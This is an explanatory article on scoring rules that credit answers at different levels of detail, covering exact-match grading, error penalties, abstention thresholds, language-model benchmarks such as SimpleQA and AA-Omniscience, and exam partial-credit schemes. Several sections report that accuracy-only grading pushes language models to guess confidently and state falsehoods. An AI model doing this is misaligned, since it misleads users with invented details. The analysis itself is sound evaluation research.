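# Scoring rules that reward specific answers without rewarding overconfident guessing

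## The problem of grading answers that differ in detail

Many factual questions have several true answers that differ only in how much detail they give. For example, "14 March 1879", "1879", "the 1870s" and "the 1800s" are all correct answers to the question of when Albert Einstein was born. Graders have to decide how many points each answer earns. Teachers do this when they mark exams, as do researchers when they test language models, the programs that generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

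How graders score answers that differ in detail affects what people say when they are unsure. It also affects models, because developers select and train them partly on such scores. If a question asks for a date, for example, crediting only the full date gives people a reason to guess one, while giving equal credit to any true answer gives them a reason to stay vague. The main difficulty is discouraging one of these habits without encouraging the other.

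### Terms and an example

A *fine* answer gives more detail than a *coarse* one. The four replies about Einstein form an *answer ladder*, a list ordered from coarse to fine in which each answer implies all the coarser ones. Anyone who gets the day right also gets the year, decade and century right, so a person's confidence can never fall as the answer gets coarser.

Suppose someone's best guess at a birth date is 14 March 1879, and they give it a probability of 0.50 of being right to the day, 0.80 to the year, 0.95 to the decade and 0.99 to the century. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is familiar. Ellinger and Groh (2026) illustrate it with the same birth date in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*. In their example, a model answers the question several times, and its replies agree on 1879 but disagree about the day and month.

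A *scoring rule* assigns points to a reply after the grader compares it with the truth. The answerer does not know the truth and can only work out an *expected score*, which is the sum of the points for each outcome multiplied by its probability. *Abstention* is a reply that commits to no answer, such as "I don't know". Suppose a rule gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstention. Naming the day, with a 0.50 chance of being right, then has an expected score of 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × (−1) = 0, the same as abstention. The rule's *break-even probability* is therefore 0.50, and answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above that.

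### Specificity

The four replies also differ in *specificity*, or how far each one narrows the possibilities. Ellinger and Groh measure this with logarithms. They start from a window of 1,000 years, treat every day in it as equally likely, and compare the window with the span of time that an answer leaves open:

specificity = log(1,000 / span in years) ÷ log(1,000 / span of one day in years)

The 1,000-year window contains about 365,000 days, so the divisor is log(365,000), or 5.56 in base 10. Naming the century narrows the window tenfold and scores log(10) / 5.56 = 1 / 5.56 = 0.18. Naming the decade narrows it a hundredfold and scores 2 / 5.56 = 0.36, and naming the year narrows it a thousandfold and scores 3 / 5.56 = 0.54. Naming the day scores 5.56 / 5.56 = 1.00.

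On the logarithmic scale, each tenfold narrowing adds 0.18 wherever it occurs, and the 365-fold step from year to day adds 0.46, nearly half of the whole scale. If specificity were instead the share of the window that an answer rules out, the century would score 0.90 and the year 0.999, and the day would add almost nothing.

The choice of window is a judgement, and it changes the specificity values. A person who already knows that Einstein was born in the 1800s learns nothing from the answer "the 1800s". With a window of 100 years instead of 1,000, the century scores 0, the decade 0.22 and the year 0.44. Specificity also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. "3 July 1912" is wrong but still has a specificity of 1.00, so a scoring rule has to account for both correctness and specificity.

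### When only the exact answer counts

The table shows how the four replies and an abstention score under two simple rules. One gives a point only for the exact day, and the other gives a point for any true reply.

| Reply | Probability of being right | Specificity | Expected score, exact day only | Expected score, any true reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1879 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
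| 1879 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.80 |
| the 1870s | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.95 |
| the 1800s | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.99 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact-match accuracy gives credit only when the reply matches a single reference answer, here the full date. Naming the day is then the best policy, even at far lower confidence. Someone who knows only the year and picks a day at random will be wrong 364 times out of 365, but their expected score of 1/365, or about 0.003, is still higher than the zero they would get for giving only the year.

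Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this incentive helps explain why language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They observe that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit to a reply that leaves out a dubious detail. A birth date can be such a detail. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a widely used chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong, when the researchers asked for Kalai's birthday.

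Some test designers avoid the ambiguity by fixing the level of detail in the question. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They required their question writers to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of just "when". Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) follow the same practice in *SimpleQA Verified*, a corrected selection of 1,000 of those questions. One of their questions asks for the day, month and year in which the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born.

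This is fairer than marking "1896" wrong when the question never asked for a day, but it gives no credit for partial knowledge. Both tests have three grades (correct, incorrect and not attempted), and a true reply that omits part of the reference answer counts as not attempted, as does "I don't know". Haas and colleagues apply this to numbers too, so "more than 50k" is not an attempt if the reference answer is 120,000 citations. A model that gives only the right year for Racim would therefore receive the same grade as one that says it doesn't know. People also give incomplete answers. When Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions as a check, seven of the 41 real errors they found were incomplete replies, such as a year where the question asked for month and year.

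### When any true answer counts

The opposite rule gives full credit to every true reply. The expected score of each reply is then its probability of being right, so the century is the best of the four at 0.99. "In the last thousand years" has an even higher expected score, although its specificity is zero. A penalty for errors does not help by itself, because with −1 for a wrong answer, the century still has an expected score of 0.98 and the day has 0.

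Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, an early test of truthfulness in language models, with 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. They pointed out that a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful by this definition, so they also had human judges rate how informative each answer was, meaning whether it reduced the uncertainty that the question raised.

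The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but answers that were both true and informative to only 21%. More than half of its true answers were therefore uninformative. The human participant's figures were 94% and 87%. Lin and colleagues also found that larger models were generally less truthful but more informative. In their example, the smallest GPT-3 model was asked what happens if you smash a mirror and replied, truly, that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Scoring for truth alone would rank the smallest model's answer higher, even though it is less informative.

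Haas and colleagues now count TruthfulQA among the tests that modern models have saturated, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The remedy, a yes-or-no judgement of informativeness, was also limited. It rules out "No comment", but "the 1800s" would presumably pass just as a full birth date would, since both reduce uncertainty about when the person was born.

### GRANOLA QA

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed GRANOLA QA, a form of evaluation in which each question has reference answers at several levels of detail. They took an existing set of questions about people, places and works, looked up descriptions of the entities in the public database Wikidata, and prompted a language model to write true answers in order of detail. For the author of *The Golden Gate*, the answers are "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist".

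The grader then computes accuracy and informativeness. Accuracy is the share of replies that match the ladder at any level. Informativeness depends on which level the reply matched, and credit shrinks by a constant factor with each step away from the most specific answer. A false reply scores zero, and Ellinger and Groh note that an abstention does too.

In the birth date example, the best reply depends on the shrinking factor, r. The day has an expected informativeness of 0.50, the year 0.80r, the decade 0.95r² and the century 0.99r³. The day is the best reply if r is below about 0.63, the year from there up to 0.84, the decade from 0.84 to 0.96, and the century above that. A designer can therefore make any of the four replies optimal by choosing r, and nothing about birth dates determines which value to choose. Whatever r is, a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer, so someone with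 almost no idea of the date still does better on average by guessing.

Yona and colleagues also proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), a way for a model to choose its level of detail. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, then combines the replies into the most specific answer consistent with them. If the replies are "14 March 1879", "10 March 1879" and "April 1879", the combined answer is "1879". If the replies have nothing meaningful in common, the model abstains. The method uses agreement as a sign of confidence, which can mislead because a model may repeat the same false year every time.

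Yona and colleagues found that with standard decoding, models tended to give specific answers that were often wrong. DRAG raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average, which is good evidence that the models had partial knowledge that didn't show in their exact answers. But accuracy here means being correct at any level of detail, which gives coarser answers an advantage regardless of how the model arrives at them.

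Later results show how large the advantage can be. Before training models to adapt their level of detail, Ellinger and Groh tried reducing every date to a fixed level. Reducing dates of birth and death to the year raised Ministral 3 3B's accuracy from 38% to 75%. Reducing them to the century raised the smaller LFM2.5-1.2B's accuracy from 14% to 87%. Ellinger and Groh also computed a score that gives a true answer points equal to its specificity, an abstention 0 and a false answer −1. LFM's century-level answers averaged 0.03 on this score, barely above the 0 for abstaining.

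The same researchers tested DRAG on four publicly available models of 1.2 to 31 billion parameters, with separate questions about dates and places. The specificity-based score rose in six of the eight combinations of model and subject, but accuracy rose in only three. Part of the problem was that LFM sometimes repeated parts of its instructions in the combining step instead of merging the sampled answers. The 20-point gain therefore can't be expected from every model.

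Another comparison by Ellinger and Groh shows that such a rule can favor vague answers. On questions from the GRANOLA collection, they ranked a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error, and used detail only to separate two correct answers. Under this ranking, generic replies such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model tested.

### Four tests for a scoring rule

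Each of the two simple rules favors a single level of detail for everybody. This is a defect, because someone who is 98% sure of the day should not have to answer in the same way as someone who is 5% sure. For any rule, we should therefore ask what an honest answerer should say, meaning someone who uses their real beliefs to pick the reply with the best expected score. For the beliefs in the table, the year and the decade are both reasonable replies, and the choice between them depends on how much harm an error would do.

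Two changes to the example test whether a rule rewards guessing or vagueness. The first lowers the probability of the day from 0.50 to 0.05 and leaves the others as they are. If the day is still the best reply, as it is under exact-match accuracy, the rule rewards a detail that the answerer believes to be false. The second instead raises the probability of the day from 0.50 to 0.98 and puts the year and the decade between 0.98 and 0.99. If the century is still the best reply, as it is when any true answer gets full credit, the rule rewards the answerer for withholding a detail that is almost certain.

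Grading methods also differ in how much information the grader needs. Exact matching needs one reference answer per question. GRANOLA QA needs a ladder of answers from specific to general, and a measure of specificity also needs a starting window, the full range of possible answers. The width of each step on the ladder is already known for dates, but for places it has to be counted. Ellinger and Groh counted 1,092 cities in their data and found that naming the country typically narrowed the possibilities to 32, for a specificity of 0.50. For an answer such as "a Scottish novelist", there is no obvious list to count. Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *Granuscore*, tried to avoid needing a list by estimating the level of detail from the wording alone.

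## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

Exact-match accuracy encourages guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Examiners have long countered this with negative marking, which takes points away for wrong answers, and some designers of language-model tests now do the same. For machines, the idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Kalai and colleagues cite that paper as a classic source.

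### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the *error penalty*. Someone with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = (1 + L)p − L

This is above zero when p is greater than the *confidence threshold*, t = L/(1 + L). With no penalty the threshold is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a positive expected score. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. In the birth date example, the answerer is 50% sure of the day. If only the day counts as correct, naming it has an expected score of 0 at L = 1, −1 at L = 3 and −4 at L = 9.

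A grader can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstaining. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. Answering then has an expected score of p, the probability that the answer is right, so it is better than abstaining when p is greater than t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scale into the one with penalties. For t = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 0.25, 0 and −0.75 after subtracting, then 1, 0 and −3 after dividing. Both steps preserve the order of expected scores, so the best reply is the same on either scale. Proper scoring rules for stated probabilities can be built by combining single-threshold scores like these.

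The formula doesn't determine which penalty to use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. They also note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify how much better each is than the next.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

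Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice when a grader gives 1 point for a correct reply and 0 for everything else. Whatever the answerer believes, at least one reply has some chance of earning the point, while abstaining earns nothing. The proof assumes only that the grader accepts at least one reply as correct.

The researchers also argue that some uncertainty is unavoidable. A private person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only by memorizing it. In a simplified setting, they show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict the next word should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They made the case about incentives in OpenAI's September 2025 preprint, and the April 2026 journal article reports an experiment from February 2026.

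"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten evaluations that feature on popular leaderboards to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly false answer.

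OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly and its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which abstained on most of them. With a penalty of L = 1, GPT-5-mini would rank higher, with a net score of about −5 points per 100 questions compared with about −56 for o4-mini.

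### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the grader will score its answers. A *stated rule*, which they call an open rubric, might give abstaining 75% of the credit for a correct answer. Without one, a model has to infer whether it is in an examination where guessing is sensible or in a conversation where it isn't. When they told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini that errors carried no penalty, both answered nearly every question. GPT-5-mini, which had been less accurate because it abstained more often, became the more accurate of the two, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

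They then tested whether stated rules would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice. If the two answers agree, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows average scores per question without and with this safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Score at L = 1, rule not stated | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
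|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every penalized score, so a developer who selects on accuracy would reject it. Mentioning the penalty in the question also helped without the check, raising Grok 4's penalized score from 0.02 to 0.22.

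The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, which is worse than if they had always answered "I don't know". At L = 3, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right. All four models now have newer successors, and Kalai and colleagues ran them with default settings, so the results are better evidence about the scoring rules than about which model is best. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, which makes unstated rules closer to everyday use.

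### Whether models follow the stated threshold

A model can abstain more after reading a rule without applying the rule's threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated increased abstention from use of the threshold in small open models. The main set was 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three training stages of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon asked each checkpoint 500 short factual questions under several wordings of the rule.

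With the threshold at 0.75, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only the answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. Under the rule, raising the threshold should increase abstention, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points without the added line and by 0.8 points with it.

Low confidence could explain the flat response, even in a model that follows the threshold. If a model's confidence is below 50% on nearly every question, it should abstain on nearly all of them at any threshold from 0.5 up. One checkpoint abstained on 483 of the 500 questions at the lowest threshold, and when Moon required it to answer those questions, it was right only 32% of the time. An abstention rate of 93% also had little room to rise. However, four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions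 with the same line, and raising the threshold still added at most 3.4 points.

A model that declines a question at a low threshold should also decline it at a higher one if its beliefs stay the same. Without the extra line, the checkpoints failed to do this on an average of 13.5% of a larger set of 1,000 questions, and the worst failed on 40%. The wording of the scoring rule had a larger effect than the threshold in it. At the same threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a line that permitted abstention without mentioning a threshold produced 55%.

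In another test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain, so the models didn't have to estimate their own confidence. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two models with 14 billion parameters did much better (0.46 and 0.31), but on ordinary questions their abstention rate rose by only about 3 points between the lowest and highest thresholds. Moon's result may not extend to the strongest systems, since Kalai and colleagues' much larger models did abstain more as the threshold rose. It does show that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is following the rule.

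Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried a richer prompt that asks the model for its confidence, announces payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and adds five principles about truthfulness and responsibility. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected payoff is 2p − 1, so answering beats abstaining when p is above 0.70. Whenever the model abstained, they then made it guess, to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

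On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Only telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain was less dependable. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and the small Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

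Zong and colleagues measured the quality of abstention as the share of would-be wrong answers the model withheld, minus the share of would-be right answers it withheld. They compared the prompt with a simpler method that ranks answers by stated confidence and withholds the lowest. Averaged over three models, the prompt improved the measure by 28.7%, but most of that came from Llama, which rose from 0.275 with the simpler method to 0.490 with the prompt. GPT-5 mini scored slightly lower with the prompt (0.444) than with the simpler method (0.482).

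The prompt also fell short under its own scoring rule, because all three models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. GPT-5 mini's answers were right 64.5% of the time, for an average score of 0.645 − 0.355 = 0.29 per answer, compared with 0.4 for abstaining. The same calculation gives about 0.36 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and −0.03 for Llama.

The models also responded unevenly to the announced penalties and rewards. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, answering became worthwhile only above 99% confidence, but GPT-5 mini withheld 47% of the answers it would have gotten wrong, compared with 48% before. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, which makes abstaining the best reply to every question, increased that share to 78%. A penalty for wrong answers and a reward for abstaining can set the same confidence threshold,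 but models evidently respond to them differently.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can instead estimate the probability that an answer is correct and have a separate program compare it with the threshold. Moon did this by asking each model in a fresh conversation whether its own answer was right, then adjusting the probabilities using questions with known answers. With the program deciding at a threshold of 0.5, the models answered 46% of the questions, against 7% when they decided themselves with the "I abstain" line, and all 12 checkpoints scored higher. At 0.75 there was no clear difference. The adjustment also depended on the type of question. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, using the program scored worse than always abstaining.

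In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to decide when to abstain. In one, they trained a separate copy of the model as a selector, which judges whether a proposed answer is correct. In the other, they taught the answering model itself to answer or abstain through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good replies. A right answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong one lost t points and an abstention scored 0, which is the threshold rule on another scale. They tested thresholds (t) of 0.65 and 0.85.

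| Method, on 2,000 TriviaQA questions | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best of four kinds of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Filter on the original model's confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 |

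The selector answered more questions than the confidence filter and made fewer errors, and its advantage held in all three training runs. On 500 questions from another collection, NQ-Open, it again beat the filter on average but scored −0.012, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. This matches Moon's finding that confidence estimates fitted on one kind of question can fail on another.

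The results for reinforcement learning varied too much between runs to support a conclusion. Terven and colleagues identify one difficulty with the method itself, which compares several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others. If every sampled reply is an answer, a higher threshold subtracts the same amount from all of them and the comparison does not change. The model can learn about the penalty for errors only when some of the replies are abstentions.

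Moon found a different problem when training one model to follow the rule at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the untrained threshold of 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but asking it to reply in a few words raised this to over 93%. A second version, trained at four thresholds, did answer less as the threshold rose, but the same request still made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

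Grading mistakes matter more under a penalty, because marking a right answer wrong lowers the score by 1 + L points instead of 1. Terven and colleagues sampled 150 replies from separate groups, sorted by automatic grade and by the filters' decisions, and had a person review them with help from ChatGPT. Of the replies that automatic matching had marked wrong, 40 turned out to be correct, but because of how the sample was drawn, these counts don't give the overall error rate. Correcting the grades of the reviewed replies barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

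### Public benchmarks that subtract points

Some public tests now penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues mention that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score", which gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. *AA-Omniscience*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses the same penalty for 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains scores 0.

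When the company introduced the test, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43, so the strongest models had become clearly better than a program that always abstains, at least when L = 1.

Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so its index of 43 implies that it answered about 24% wrongly. With a larger penalty of L = 3, the same replies would score 67 − 3 × 24 = −5, though a model told about the larger penalty might abstain more often.

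Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct. This rate is a poor guide by itself. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined most of the questions, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The rate can even get worse as a model learns more. For every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 24 wrong answers and nine other replies that were not correct, so its rate was 24/33, or 73%. If it answered one of those nine questions correctly instead, the rate would rise to 24/32, or 75%.

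In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy or were already public, and revised ambiguous ones. In the company's overall ranking of models, accuracy on the new version counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. This combination has no fixed confidence threshold, because how much one more wrong answer raises the hallucination rate depends on how many questions the model already gets right.

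Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on the new version and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's model had the lowest hallucination rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. If this news report is accurate, Gemini 4 Carbon answered at most 2.3% of the questions wrongly and would score at least 24 even at L = 9. That would be a large change from the models Kalai and colleagues tested, although the questions were different.

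Artificial Analysis (2026) also now phrases the "I don't know" option in ten different ways in a multiple-choice version of the test, to allow for the effect of wording. Moon's results suggest that this is sensible, since a model's willingness to abstain can depend heavily on how the question offers that option.

### Partial knowledge under an error penalty

None of these rules specifies how to score a true but imprecise answer, such as the year from someone who doesn't know the day, so the score depends on how the grader treats such answers. The table gives expected scores at L = 3 for the beliefs in the birth date example.

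| Reply | Probability of being right | Coarse replies count as correct | Coarse replies count as not attempted | Coarse replies count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1879 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1879 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| the 1870s | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.15 | −3.00 |
| the 1800s | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.03 | −3.00 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If any true reply counts as correct, naming the century has the highest expected score at every penalty L. The expected score, (1 + L)p − L, rises with the probability p that the reply is correct, and the least specific reply is the most likely to be correct. A larger penalty widens the gap in expected score between naming the century and naming the day.

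If only the day counts, a penalty stops wild guessing. Someone who is 5% sure of the day should abstain, and someone who is 98% sure should name it. But the person in the table should say "I don't know" instead of giving the year. SimpleQA's grades correspond to the "not attempted" column, because a true year earns nothing and a false year is an error. Adding a penalty to such a test makes giving the year worse than abstaining. AA-Omniscience grades partial answers separately, but its hallucination rate treats them like abstentions.

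A grader could also accept the year and anything finer. The year is then the best reply at L = 3, with an expected score of 0.20, but at L = 9 its expected score falls to −1.00 and the answerer should abstain. If the grader also accepts the decade, "the 1870s" is best under both penalties. The best reply therefore depends on the level of detail the designer requires, which is the same for everyone who takes the test.

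The grader has to give the year its own credit to make it worth offering alongside the day. Suppose a true year earns v points and a false one loses the same L as any other error, which is called a *flat penalty*. Offering the year has an expected score of 0.80v − 0.20L, which is positive only if v is greater than L/4. A true year therefore has to earn more than 0.25 points at L = 1, 0.75 at L = 3, and 2.25 at L = 9, where it would earn over twice the credit for the exact day.

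## Partial credit in examinations

Examiners faced the problem of partial knowledge long before anyone tested language models. A student who can rule out two of four options knows something about the question, but giving marks only for the right answer doesn't measure that knowledge. Test designers have tried penalties, partial marks and confidence ratings. To compare these methods, suppose a student gives options A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 of being right.

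### Negative marking

*Negative marking*, also known as formula scoring, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −1/(n − 1) for a wrong answer, where n is the number of options. With four options the penalty is 1/3, so a blind guess has an expected score of 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) collected 21 scoring rules from 258 sources and traced this one to a 1924 publication by Holzinger. The SAT, an American college admissions test, adopted negative marking in 1953, according to *Test item response time and the response likelihood* (2009).

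The examinee in the example should answer A, for an expected score of 0.50 − 0.50/3 = 0.33. A penalty of 1/3 sets the confidence threshold at 1/4, and the most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 1/4, so leaving the question blank never has a higher expected score than choosing that option. Negative marking removes the expected gain from blind guessing, but an examinee who can rule out even one option still gains on average by guessing among the rest.

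### Naming several options or crossing some out

Dressel and Schmid proposed in 1953 that examinees mark as many options as they need to be sure of including the right one. Coombs, Milholland and Womer described the reverse method in 1956, in which examinees cross out the options they believe to be wrong. With four options, each wrong option crossed out earns 1 point, and crossing out the right one loses 3.

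If an option has probability p of being right, crossing it out has an expected score of

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 3 = 1 − 4p

This is positive exactly when p is below 1/4. The total is a sum of one such term for each option crossed out, so the decision about C doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among A, B and D. With n options, the penalty is n − 1 and the threshold is 1/n. In the example, crossing out D adds 0.80 points and C adds 0.40, while B would subtract 0.20 and A would subtract 1.00. The best reply is to cross out C and D, which gives 1.20 points out of a possible 3.

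Naming a subset of the options gives the same scores as crossing options out, if the grader treats the unnamed options as crossed out. Naming k of the four options earns 4 − k points if the right one is among them and loses k points otherwise. Naming one option earns 3 points or loses 1, three times the scores under negative marking. Elimination scoring therefore allows every reply that negative marking allows, as well as less specific ones, such as naming two options.

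Elimination scoring does not always favor a less specific answer when confidence is low. An examinee who gives option A a probability of 0.28 and options B, C and D 0.24 each should cross out all but A, leaving an answer that is probably wrong. A heavier penalty prevents this. If crossing out the right option loses the examinee 9 points, the probability below which an option should be crossed out falls to 1/10, so this examinee should cross out nothing.

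Arnold and Arnold devised a less generous version, which Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018) tried in real examinations for *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*. In a question with n options, crossing out the right one always loses 1/(n − 1). Crossing out x wrong options and keeping the right one earns x / ((n − x)(n − 1)), which in a four-option question is 1/9, 1/3 and 1 for one, two and three wrong options. The table compares the two versions, with Coombs's scores divided by three so that the maximum is 1.

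| Options left in | Probability that the right one is among them | Expected score, Coombs | Expected score, Arnold and Arnold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A, B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A, B, C | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| All four | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Under the adapted rule the examinee should name A alone, as should anyone who thinks one option is the most likely. Leaving in two options earns the same credit as the average score from guessing between them when they are equally likely, so an examinee who leans towards one has a higher expected score from guessing it than from leaving in both. The rule offers people who dislike risk a safe alternative to guessing, but someone who only wants the best expected score has no reason to choose that alternative.

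### Probabilities and certainty levels

In 1965 the statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed collecting a probability for every option. One scoring method subtracts from 1 the squared difference between each stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If an examinee's honest probabilities for options A to D are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, they score 1 − (0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05²) = 0.635 when A is right and −0.265 when D is right. Their expected score is 0.365, compared with 0.25 for giving every option 0.25 and 0 for putting everything on A. This is a proper scoring rule, so no other set of probabilities would have a higher expected score. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes university courses that grade examinations by stated probabilities.

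Certainty-based marking requires less of the examinee, who gives one answer and a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, set the marks at 1, 2 or 3 for a right answer and 0, −2 or −6 for a wrong one. If the examinee has probability p of being right, the expected scores at the three levels are p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6. Level 1 has the highest expected score when p is below 2/3, level 2 when p is between 2/3 and 0.80, and level 3 when p is above 0.80. Our examinee should answer A at level 1, for an expected score of 0.50. A wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks, so a guess at that level always has a higher expected score than a blank, but a correct guess there earns only a third of the marks for a correct answer at level 3.

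Small changes to the marks can ruin the scheme. In *Confidence-Based Marking*, Gardner-Medwin discusses a variant with penalties of −1, −2 and −3. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score at level C is C × (2p − 1), so level 3 is best when p is above one half and a blank is best when it is below. A cautious student who followed the instructions and used level 1 or 2 would score less than a brash student who never used those levels.

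### Trials with students

Vanderoost and colleagues compared the adapted elimination rule with negative marking in the final examinations of 683 medical students in Leuven. First-year master's students took pediatrics (40 questions) under elimination and gynecology (80 questions) under negative marking, and second-year students did the reverse. Every question had five options. Because students under different rules in the same course were also in different years, the researchers adjusted for the students' other grades and looked for effects that appeared in both courses.

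Average scores didn't differ significantly between the rules, but students answered differently. Over 95% of students crossed out only some of the wrong options on at least one question, and they did so on 15% to 19% of questions on average. Blanks fell by about 5 percentage points and single answers by about 11. Vanderoost and colleagues interpreted the drop in single answers as indirect evidence of less guessing. Under this rule, a partial reply never has a higher expected score than choosing the likeliest option, so students who gave partial replies either found the remaining options equally likely or accepted a lower expected score to reduce their risk. Only 27% of students answered the follow-up questionnaire. They reported less stress under elimination, but their slight preference for it was not statistically significant. Some students and teachers objected to giving partial credit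 when a student fails to cross out a dangerously wrong treatment.

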